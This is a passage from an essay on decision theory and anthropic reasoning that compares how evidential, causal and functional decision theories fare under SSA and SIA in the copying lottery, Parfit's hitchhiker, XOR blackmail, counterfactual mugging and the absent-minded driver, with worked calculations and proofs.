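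Adam does need EDT, or something like it, to form the intention *in order to* get a deer. A CDT agent in his place might expect the deer just as confidently if it expected to form the intention. But it would hold fixed whether a deer was already on its way, so it would see no benefit in forming the intention. CDT would therefore keep Adam from adopting the scheme, but it wouldn't correct his forecast, and he could still act badly on that forecast, for example by not going hunting.

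Bostrom argues that the forecast is less absurd than it looks. Adam's intention would be evidence of a deer without causing one, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain. An outside observer who knew the same objective facts would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. If Adam had tried the scheme, he would almost certainly have been disappointed. Bostrom adds that any method of reasoning from probabilities misleads some people in unusual positions, and the position of the first two humans is very unusual. These points defend SSA against the charge that it implies psychic powers. But Adam can know all of this and SSA still tells him to expect a deer, which Bostrom himself finds "deeply counterintuitive". He takes this as a reason to let the reference class vary.

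Bostrom also gives a version that humanity might carry out. A world government learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts will probably damage human settlements, and it resolves to increase the human population enormously if any of them happens. Under SSA, adopting the resolution lowers the probability of the bursts. Bostrom says that non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan if the bursts were harmful enough, while causal theories would reject it, provided that a series of predicted bursts failing to occur would not be evidence that the resolution had prevented them.

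### A version that defeats the minimal rule

Minimal-reference-class SSA avoids both schemes as they stand. Someone has the lottery player's evidence whether the ticket wins or loses, so the player's credence in winning stays at 1%. The same reasoning applies to Adam and the deer. SSA does worse if the reference class is all observers, because in a world with billions of other people, the share of observers who have the player's evidence is about 1,001 times larger if the ticket wins. The player's credence in winning is then again about 91%.

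Finnveden reports that a similar scheme works against EDT with SSA. He credits Vivek Hebbar with combining the lottery with the Dutch book from *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. To build such a scheme against the minimal rule, one can give the agent a random number from 1 to 1,000 before it decides. If the ticket wins, the agent makes 999 copies of itself, one for each of the other numbers.

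Suppose the agent sees 437. If the ticket wins, somebody is certain to see 437, so the minimal rule leaves the prior of 0.01 unchanged. If the ticket loses, the only observer had a 1/1,000 chance of seeing 437, so the rule leaves just 0.99/1,000 = 0.00099. The credence in winning is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.91

An EDT agent that considers the number irrelevant to its choice will again buy the ticket. This resembles Yudkowsky's trick of showing each copy a slightly different scene.

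### The smoking lesion

Critics have long accused EDT of choosing acts because they would be good news. Their classic example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to smoking and −1,000 to cancer. Suppose also that 20% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer.

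EDT values smoking at 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −190 and abstaining at −0.01 × 1,000 = −10, so it seems to recommend abstaining, even though abstaining appears to avoid only the bad news and not the illness. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking is better by 10 whether or not the agent has the lesion. FDT agrees with CDT, as it usually does about symptoms.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls schemes like the lottery "managing the anthropic news" and accepts that they are counterintuitive. But it argues that they pose no new kind of problem for EDT, because they have the same structure as the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail, where an agent pays a blackmailer because paying is evidence that a disaster hasn't happened. People who already accept EDT's answers in those cases can accept them here too. The essay grants that copying oneself makes the problem look more practical, but questions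 whether a principle becomes less acceptable when its odd consequences are easier to bring about.

The lottery and the smoking lesion share a structure, since in both the agent picks an act for what it indicates. But in the lottery, the correlation between buying and winning appears only when one counts observers instead of tickets. A statistician who studied the population in the smoking lesion would find that smokers get cancer more often, whereas a study of lottery players would show that 1% of those who buy and copy win, the same as for anyone else who buys a ticket. An EDT agent that doesn't update would therefore turn down the lottery plan, but it would still have to deal with the smoking lesion.

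The usual defence of EDT in the smoking case doesn't work here either. If the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent that has noticed its craving learns nothing more about the lesion from its choice, so smoking is permissible under EDT. The lottery player's choice is linked to winning because it determines how many copies a win will produce, and the player can't remove that link by introspection.

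Commitment also helps less here than in Sleeping Beauty, where Beauty could commit on Sunday. In Finnveden's plan, the agent copies the moment when it decides what to commit to. At that moment, an agent using EDT with SIA values a commitment to donate at $10 and a commitment to buy and copy at $91. The agent could avoid this by committing earlier, but only if it didn't consider copying that earlier moment instead.

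One commenter on Finnveden's work attributes the problem to EDT favoring actions that are good news, rather than to the update, and suggests that a theory like FDT wouldn't buy the ticket. That depends on what the FDT agent believes when it chooses. Suppose it updates by SIA and holds fixed whether the ticket would win. If it expects to buy, it is 91% confident that the ticket is a winner, and it compares $91 from buying with $10 from donating. If it expects to donate, its confidence is 1% and it donates. If it gives probability q to buying, SIA multiplies the prior odds of a winning ticket by 1 + 1,000q, and buying looks better whenever q is above 1%. So even an agent that doesn't favor actions for being good news can choose to buy the ticket if it updates first and then counts what all its copies do as a result of its choice.

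## Parfit's hitchhiker: functional decision theory and observations that depend on the choice

The agent's choice changes how many observers share its evidence in the lottery, whereas in Parfit's hitchhiker the choice determines whether anybody has the evidence at all. There are no copies in Parfit's hitchhiker, so there is no double counting, but an agent that updates on what it sees still does badly.

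The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay for the ride on arrival. The driver can't make her pay, but can tell in advance whether she will, and leaves her behind if she won't. In the version in *Operationalizing FDT*, the rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1.

Suppose the hitchhiker has reached town. A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can put her back in the desert, so she gets 999 if she pays and 1,000 if she doesn't. An EDT agent who updates already knows that she is in town, so paying would only be evidence that she is poorer by 1. Either agent would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert, where she gets 0.

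Both agents would bind themselves to pay if they could do so before the driver decides. If the driver is right with probability r, a policy of paying is worth 999r and a policy of keeping the money is worth 1,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above about 50.03%, which is barely above chance.

Changing the update rule doesn't help. At most one person is ever in town facing this decision, so SIA and minimal-reference-class SSA both just rule out the worlds where she is still in the desert. Oesterheld's proof that the minimal rule leads EDT agents to the *ex ante* optimal policy doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an agent's choice can't affect whether it has its evidence. (The proof does apply if the driver predicts her choice by simulating her arrival in town. Somebody then sees the town whatever her policy is, and an EDT agent who uses the minimal rule pays, provided that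 the simulated hitchhiker cares about the real one.)

### Changing the output instead of the act

FDT agents pay the driver. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) explains why by adapting a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. Pearl draws a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. To work out an act's effects, one sets the act's variable to some value, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates only the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

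A CDT agent applies this procedure to its physical act, and an FDT agent applies it to the output of its decision procedure. Whatever computes or predicts that output lies downstream of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the world. Anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other giving it too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink.

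The hitchhiker in town then reasons as follows:

1. What I am settling is whether my decision procedure pays on reaching town.
2. If it pays, the driver predicts this and rescues me, and I end up with 1,000 − 1 = 999.
3. If it keeps the money, the driver predicts that and leaves me in the desert, and I end up with 0.
4. So I pay.

When the FDT hitchhiker imagines keeping the money, she imagines never having reached town, even though she can see it around her. She can do this because FDT agents, as Yudkowsky and Soares define them, use an observation to determine which variable to set, rather than conditioning their beliefs on it. In town, she sets the variable for what her procedure does in town, and in the desert she would set a different one.

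### Cutting arrows and forgetting observations

*Operationalizing FDT* (Vivek Hebbar, March 2026) separates two steps in this reasoning. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. But the hitchhiker has already observed that she is in town, which is downstream of her procedure's output. An exact version of FDT therefore has to specify whether she forgets such observations before comparing her options. It also has to specify whether she cuts the arrows into her choice, as a CDT agent does, or keeps them and conditions on the choice, as an EDT agent does.

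| | Keep observations that depend on the choice | Forget them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the arrows into the choice | Keeps the money (1,000 against 999) | Pays (999 against 0) |
| Leave the arrows in place | Keeps the money (this is updating EDT) | Pays (999 against 0) |

In the hitchhiker case, only forgetting makes a difference. Cutting the arrows matters when the choice and the outcome have a common cause, such as the lesion in the smoking case. Hebbar finds it unclear which of the two paying versions is better, but an agent that leaves the arrows in place seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does, because its choice is evidence about theirs.

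### Two boxes, a coin and a letter

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, an agent looks at two open boxes. Box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full, and has otherwise left B empty. The agent sees the million. CDT agents and updating EDT agents take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent treats the contents of B as depending on its output. If it would take the $1,000 on finding B empty, the two policies are worth

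Taking only B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

Taking both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

so it leaves the $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the million as the rescue and the $1,000 as the fare. Some philosophers would pay the driver but still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the two stories make different features vivid, and that cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. They add that an EDT agent that updates would pay for a blindfold, because it takes only box B when it can't see inside. Paying to avoid information conflicts with the usual view in economics that a rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off.

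An observation that doesn't depend on the choice can also cause trouble. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100, so CDT agents and updating EDT agents refuse, although before the toss a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. The coin toss doesn't depend on the choice, so it isn't enough to forget whatever does, and the agent also has to refrain from updating on the coin.

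CDT and updating EDT agents act alike in these three cases but differently in XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that asks for it. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she would pay, or it has termites and she wouldn't pay. She receives the letter and knows all this.

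An updating EDT agent pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. But if termites have probability t, a policy of paying costs t × 1,000,000 + (1 − t) × 1,000 on average, while a policy of refusing costs only t × 1,000,000. Paying affects when the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. A CDT agent with termites thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter, which would make the predictor wrong, whereas an FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come.

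| Agent | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, updating | Keeps the money | Takes both | Refuses | Refuses |
| EDT, updating | Keeps the money | Takes both | Refuses | Pays |
| FDT, forgetting only what depends on the choice | Pays | Takes one | Refuses | Refuses |
| FDT or EDT, never updating | Pays | Takes one | Pays | Refuses |

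The last row shows the best policy according to the prior in each case. EDT agents that never update do as well as FDT agents in all four cases, so these cases give no reason to prefer FDT to EDT without updating.

Hebbar describes a logical version of XOR blackmail in which the two methods lead to different choices. Early in life, you find a proof that either you will die soon or you will burn $10, but not both. You also find that burning the money has no causal or logical influence on whether you die. If you forget only what depends on your choice, without cutting the arrows, you burn the $10 because doing so is still evidence that you will live. If you also cut the arrows, you keep the money.

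Hebbar lists several responses without settling on one. You could burn the money because you find the evidential reasoning convincing. You could keep it because burning it wouldn't save you, or because you would have wanted to commit to keeping it before you found the proof. You could also reject the story. The homeowner learned of the link between paying and termites from a letter, but an agent that doesn't update on observations can't learn of it that way. It is also hard to see how anyone could prove a link between burning the money and dying if burning it had no influence on dying.

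### Why FDT agents also double count

Forgetting observations that depend on the choice gets the hitchhiker out of the desert, but FDT agents still double count because FDT, like EDT, evaluates one decision by the effects of what several agents do. Beauty runs the same decision procedure at each awakening, so when she imagines it accepting a bet on tails, she imagines winning on both days if the coin landed tails. If she has updated by SIA, she therefore accepts odds of up to 4:1, like an EDT thirder. Forgetting doesn't help her, because she wakes up whatever she is going to bet. Cutting the arrows into her choice doesn't help either, because the bets at both awakenings are determined by the procedure's output, which is what she is setting.

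Hebbar therefore gives FDT agents the same fix that EDT agents need, which is never to update on observations. Beauty then stops at 2:1. Hebbar considers this fix philosophically suspicious even for EDT agents, and sees a remote chance that FDT has a more elegant solution.

The agent may still update to some extent on arguments, so the repair also needs the boundary between reasoning and using a calculator, which Hebbar admits is arbitrary. Long multiplication on paper could fall on either side, because the agent works out each line itself but reads the earlier lines off the page. Remembering the result of yesterday's proof is similarly unclear.

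An agent that never updates on observations doesn't need to forget that it is in town, because it never took that into account. The forgetting step still matters for facts that the agent learns by reasoning. Suppose the driver is a computer program, and the hitchhiker proves from its code that it will rescue her. That fact depends on the output of her own procedure, so an FDT agent ignores it when deciding whether to pay, and it pays. Forgetting doesn't help in a logical version of counterfactual mugging, where a mathematical fact that the agent has worked out replaces the coin. That fact doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so Hebbar's FDT agent keeps it in mind and refuses to pay, unless it also declines to update on its own reasoning.

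### Caring about copies who see something else

Christiano, who used the calculator bet to argue against updating on a reading, suggests that the right choice in problems like the transparent boxes depends on what the agent values or whom it identifies with. He is less sure of this than of his calculator argument. In his example, someone splits into two copies, A and B, who live in separate but otherwise identical worlds, each with a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. A copy who doesn't know which one it is should press, since its expected gain is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = $0.50. But if each copy sees its own letter, the one who sees "A" has a reason to press only if it still cares about B.

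On this view, updateless agents care about all of their copies, including those who have seen something different, while selfish agents who update care only about those who have seen the same thing. This also explains why agents would want to make themselves updateless in advance. Any two people can gain from a binding agreement to value each other's welfare, and copies who don't yet know which of them will be A are unusually well placed to make one.

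The hitchhiker case supports Christiano if there are many hitchhikers. Suppose N copies of an EDT agent each meet a driver who is right 99% of the time, and the agent cares about all the copies equally. If those who reach town pay, the drivers rescue 0.99N copies, for a total value of 0.99N × 999, or about 989N. If those who reach town keep the money, the drivers rescue only 0.01N copies by mistake, for a total of 10N. The agent therefore pays even after updating on being in town, because this observation doesn't change either total. A selfish EDT agent would still keep the money.

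The idea is harder to apply to a single hitchhiker. If she is in town, the only person her payment could benefit is a version of her who is dying in the desert and doesn't exist. Christiano suspects the difficulty comes from a confused use of the word "exist". If B receives money because of what A would decide, something in the world depends on A's reasoning, and it isn't clear in what sense A doesn't exist. Finnveden adds that it would be odd to care about copies who have had different experiences but not about versions of oneself who seem not to exist, since the distinction may rest on the same confusion.

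Treating the question as one about values doesn't solve the hitchhiker's problem. A selfish hitchhiker who updates still gets 0, and in the desert she would have paid to become someone who cared more widely.

### Supposing something impossible

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. One of his objections, explained in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that FDT agents give weight to options they no longer have. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

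Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case involving blackmail, in which paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer has a probability e of mistakenly targeting someone who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so an FDT agent refuses if e is below 0.1% and pays if it is higher. Those who refuse and are blackmailed anyway lose $1,000,000, but most people who would refuse are never threatened.

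Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that FDT agents do better. Schwarz answers that it depends on whom we count, because among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. He also notes that a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission gets the same protection. As in Christiano's account, a change in values then has the same effect as a change in decision theory.

His more basic objection is that the theory isn't fully defined. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, which has only one output for a given input. If the hitchhiker's procedure in fact pays, then imagining that it keeps the money means imagining a mathematical falsehood, and Schwarz knows of no good model of how to do that. He gives three reasons for concern:

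- In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a falsehood. If the hitchhiker's procedure kept the money, the driver would leave her in the desert, but it would be equally true that the driver would rescue her.
- An agent that supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, which rules it out, has credences that violate the laws of probability.
- The supposition concerns the procedure everywhere it runs, so one has to decide whether its outputs in other problems stay the same. If they don't, an FDT agent may choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

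Schwarz also describes a man who is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he imagines his procedure deciding against children, he must also imagine that he was probably never born. He would rather live miserably than not exist, so he has children. His existence corresponds to the hitchhiker's being in town, but setting it aside seems much less attractive. One commenter objects that such a family is impossible if every generation is certain to choose alike, since each father would need the same reason to have children. Schwarz replies that he meant an imperfect correlation, and that even on average he sees no sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

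Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT's main drawback is its lack of an account of impossible suppositions, but they call the difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be nearly certain of its own output. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has a similar problem, since a deterministic CDT agent can perform only one act but still has to imagine performing others. Schwarz denies that this involves anything impossible, because to imagine taking one box is to imagine a possible world in which one's procedure outputs "one box". He wonders why FDT agents can't likewise suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays", which is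 an ordinary claim that could be true or false.

Hebbar makes some progress on how to draw the graph by inferring which mathematical facts depend on which others from the patterns of dependence in an agent's credences, much as one infers causes from statistics. This requires credences from before the agent knew the facts. An earlier stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements, could supply them. Alternatively, one could count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share steps, which works even for facts the agent already knows. But Hebbar's procedure still begins with an intuitive sketch of the graph, which the agent then corrects, so FDT agents with different intuitions might choose differently.

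This gap matters little in the hitchhiker's case. The story specifies what the driver does for people who would pay and for people who wouldn't, so an agent can compare the two policies by its prior without supposing anything impossible. The gap matters more where FDT agents choose differently from EDT agents that never update. In the logical version of XOR blackmail, whether to burn the $10 depends on whether burning it influences one's death, and FDT doesn't yet have a precise way to determine that.

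## The absent-minded driver: why causal decision theory works with the self-indication assumption

Parfit's hitchhiker reaches town only if she would pay once she got there. The absent-minded driver always reaches one exit, but his choice there determines whether he reaches another, and he can't tell which of the two he is at. A CDT agent that updates by SIA can follow the best plan for this problem without wanting to deviate from it. This holds for every problem in which others' behaviour depends on the agent's choice only because they are exact copies of the agent.

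### The drive home

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

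Suppose the driver has to choose between always exiting, which gets him 0, and always continuing, which gets him 1. He plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting now seems worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. He wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he would have exited at the first opportunity, this must be the first exit, and he should continue after all.

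He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so in the bar he values this policy at

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, and it is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 5/4.

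### Reconsidering the plan at an exit

Suppose the driver reaches an exit and expects to follow this policy. Over many drives, he would visit the second exit twice for every three visits to the first, so SIA gives probability 3/5 to this being the first exit and 2/5 to its being the second. CDT holds fixed what he does at the other exit. His two options are then worth

Exiting: 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5

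Continuing: 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5

At p = 2/3, the driver expects to do equally well by exiting or continuing, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. For a general p, exiting is better than continuing by (6p − 4)/(1 + p), so he would rather exit if p is above 2/3 and continue if it is below. The only ratifiable policy is therefore p = 2/3, which is also the best one.

The driver now expects 8/5 from a policy that was worth 4/3 in the bar, which may seem suspicious. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a short note by the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, has an example in which a similar shift is clearly harmless. A passenger rides in a car that passes two exits he can't tell apart, continuing at each with probability 1/2. At each exit, he can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car continues past both. Before the drive, the expected profit on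 a single ticket is 1/4 · 100 − 30 = −$5. At an exit, the passenger using SIA assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first one, so the chance of continuing past both is 2/3 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and the expected profit is +$3.33.

The passenger is right to buy, because buying at every exit loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time and gains $140 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. A ticket is a bad buy at the first exit but a good one at the second, and SIA gives each exit the same weight it has in that average. The driver's 8/5 is likewise a weighted average of 4/3 at the first exit and 2 at the second.

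### What the other combinations do

An EDT driver who uses SIA treats his choice of p as settling what he does at both exits. It also affects where he should think he is, since the credence in the first exit is 1/(1 + p). He therefore maximises

1/(1 + p) · (4p − 3p²) + p/(1 + p) · (4 − 3p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. He thinks this policy is worth about 1.67 and the plan he made in the bar only 1.60. Judged in advance, his new policy is worth about 1.28 instead of 1.33.

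This formula appeared in a comment under *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post by Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory. The commenter said that it double counts drives that reach both exits, since these involve two decisions but only one payoff. The numerator is exactly 2V(p), because every drive with a nonzero payoff involves two visits. Doubling V alone wouldn't change the driver's choice, but dividing by 1 + p does. It makes him maximise his average payoff per *visit*, when he should maximise his average payoff per *drive*. A night at the motel counts twice in the average per visit, while a wrong turn at the first exit counts only once, so he exits too readily. As in the lottery with copies, the agent's choice changes the total by which SIA divides its weights.

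The table compares the four combinations from Sleeping Beauty. The halfers here use minimal-reference-class SSA and split each drive's prior probability equally between its visits.

| Driver | Chance of continuing | Value in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT with SIA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT halfer | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT halfer | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The same combinations succeed here as in Sleeping Beauty. The EDT halfer maximises V(p) because of the cancellation in Oesterheld's proof. But the CDT halfer who expects to continue with probability 2/3 gives the first exit a credence of 2/3 instead of 3/5. He therefore calculates an expected payoff of 5/3 for continuing and 4/3 for exiting, so he continues too often.

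Piccione and Rubinstein thought both ways of assigning credences were reasonable and had no firm view about which is right. But three years before Elga's paper, they used an example much like Sleeping Beauty to show that a halfer who considers each bet separately can keep accepting bets that lose money on average.

### What does the driver control?

There is a third possible answer. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy "time consistent" if the driver, on reaching an exit, wouldn't want to switch to a different policy for the rest of the drive. This assumes that his choice determines what he does now and at any later exit, but not which exit he is already at. If his credence that he is at the first exit is fixed at 3/5, he would want to switch from p = 2/3 to p = 1/3. The only policy he would keep is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 before the drive, less than any policy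 in the table.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the planning and action stages involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine his action only at that exit, though he knows he will reason the same way at the other. He therefore takes his behaviour at the other exit as given, finds the best act at his current exit, and checks that the result agrees with what he assumed. They call a policy that passes this check action-optimal. The CDT driver with SIA applied the same test above, and Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered it, calling it the "modified multiself" approach.

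They were not persuaded that it is the only correct reading. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics, they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat a change in his present act as no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

An evidential decision theorist can reasonably ask that question, but a CDT driver has an answer. He can agree that exiting now is evidence that he exits elsewhere and still ignore that evidence when choosing, because his present act doesn't cause the other one. The question doesn't support p = 4/9 either. If the driver's choice is evidence about a later exit, it is equally evidence about an earlier one, and so about whether he would have got past it. Counting both gives 0.53. The 4/9 answer suits a driver whose decision physically fixes what he does from now on, for instance by programming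 the car.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar case. At each exit, a program outputs an instruction to the driver. He can type Y to accept it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other probability from then on. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the driver believes he has always typed Y. His expected payoff from switching to a program that continues with probability 1/3 is 3/5 · 1 + 2/5 · 3 = 9/5, compared with 8/5 from typing Y. The only continuation probability at which he never has a reason to type N is 4/9.

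I don't think this counts against p = 2/3, because the keyboard changes the problem. It lets the driver exit more often at the second exit than at the first, which he couldn't do before. If he types N with probability q whenever the program asks him, his policy is worth

4/3 + q/3 − 2q²/3

when judged from the bar. This is highest at q = 1/4, where it is worth 1.375. So someone planning the trip in the bar would also want to type N some of the time.

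Itzhak Gilboa proposed a more radical reading, in which the driver consists of two independent agents, each equally likely to face the first exit, who take each other's behaviour as given. If both follow the same policy, they continue with probability 2/3. But there is also an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. They then get 4 if the one who continues comes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The real driver can't achieve this because he can't be a different agent at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think about the drive in Gilboa's terms.

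Other work extends the reading on which the driver controls only his present act. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, generalise it to games with several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. The usual kinds of equilibrium don't always exist when players forget. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies the reading to a person who must answer a series of proposals without knowing which round it is. The person chooses a probability of accepting now, weights the rounds by the probability that each is the current one, and takes their own behaviour in later rounds as given.

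### The general result and its proof

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any single-agent decision problem with forgetting, every *ex ante* optimal policy passes the modified multiself test, provided the agent may randomise. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a similar result in 2016 in terms of CDT and SIA. Her version covers problems in which an agent acts repeatedly without memory, and problems with a predictor that works by running an exact copy of the agent.

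Let F(s) be the expected number of times that the agent or a copy is in situation s, given the agent's policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected payoff of doing a in s once and following the policy everywhere else. Now suppose the agent changes its policy slightly, by moving a small probability ε from act b to act a in every situation that looks the same to it. The policy's value changes by approximately

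ε · Σ F(s) · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

The effects add up over visits because the chance that the change alters two choices is proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small.

Under SIA, the credence in being in s is F(s) divided by the expected number of visits to all the situations that look the same. The sum above is therefore that expected number multiplied by how much a CDT agent using SIA prefers a to b. If the agent prefers a and its policy sometimes prescribes b, then moving a little probability from b to a would improve the policy, so the policy wasn't optimal. A CDT agent that uses SIA and expects to follow an optimal policy therefore has no reason to depart from it.

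In the driver's case, continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses 3 at the second. He visits the first exit once per drive and the second p times on average, so the sum weighted by visits is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V.

The expected number of visits, F(s), plays the same role here as p · n in the sum for Sleeping Beauty's bets. CDT again includes this factor only when combined with SIA.

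The result assumes that a situation looks the same from every position the agent might confuse it with. This fails if, for example, the driver would recognise the first exit but couldn't tell at the second exit which one he was at. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is no longer action-optimal. The result also requires exact copies, although Cooper and colleagues extend it to many imperfect predictors.

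### Ratifiable policies that are not optimal

The converse of the theorem is false. Dai showed this by changing the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel. The driver should continue at both exits and get 2. But if he expects always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first exit, where exiting gets him 1. If he continues, he expects to exit at the second and get 0. So he exits, which makes "always exit" ratifiable, though Dai considers this reasoning "obviously crazy".

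A policy of continuing with probability p is now worth 1 − p + 2p², and three policies are ratifiable.

| Chance of continuing | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Value in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row shows the worst policy available. It is ratifiable because the slope of the *ex ante* value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. A driver is unlikely to keep to this policy, though, because he will prefer to continue as soon as he expects to continue slightly more than a quarter of the time.

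In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved exactly how the two standards are related. As Cooper and colleagues restate their theorem, a policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent with SIA if and only if no small shift of probability towards a single act would raise the *ex ante* value at a positive rate. CDT with SIA therefore checks only for improvements from small changes. If Dai's driver starts from "always exit" and begins to continue with a small probability ε, his expected payoff falls by ε because he may miss the first exit and rises by only 2ε² because he may reach the motel. The gain comes from continuing twice. The proof discards such effects of two simultaneous changes, and a CDT agent also ignores them when it holds its other choices fixed.

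The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the motel is worth a million, "always exit" is still ratifiable and gives the driver a payoff of 1. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a two-step problem in which the two choices look different to the agent. An EDT agent can also get stuck with a worse policy in that problem, as Beauty could with the button in the white and black rooms.

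EDT has an advantage when all the choices look the same. According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), the policies that pass the evidential test are then exactly the optimal ones, because changing the choice in one place changes it everywhere. An EDT halfer in Dai's version continues at both exits. So does an EDT driver with SIA, who values always continuing at 2 and always exiting at 1. Double counting gives the wrong answer in the original problem but does no harm in Dai's version, where it is the CDT driver who may go wrong. Tewolde and colleagues prove that when an agent never meets the same situation twice in one run, the same policies pass the causal and evidential tests.

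The original payoffs can also produce a poor ratifiable policy if someone offers to pay the driver to quit. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that a driver who values the trip at 4/3 in the bar would refuse an offer of 4/3 once he reaches an exit, because he then values the trip at 8/5. Suppose he is offered 1.5 at every exit. He should plan to accept, since accepting at the first exit gets him 1.5 for certain. But if he expects to refuse and to continue with probability 2/3, then at an exit he values refusing at 8/5, which is more than 1.5. Refusing is therefore ratifiable, although it gets him only 4/3 on average. Accepting is also ratifiable, because a driver who expects to accept knows that he is at the first exit and would gain nothing by driving on to accept the same offer at the second.

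### Keeping to the plan

A driver who can plan in the bar and remember the plan can avoid these traps. In Dai's version, if he decides always to continue, he expects to continue, and CDT then gives him a strong reason to do so. Aumann and colleagues accept that several policies can pass the check at the exit, and say that the driver has to coordinate with himself before he sets out, much as the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem needed a prior agreement.

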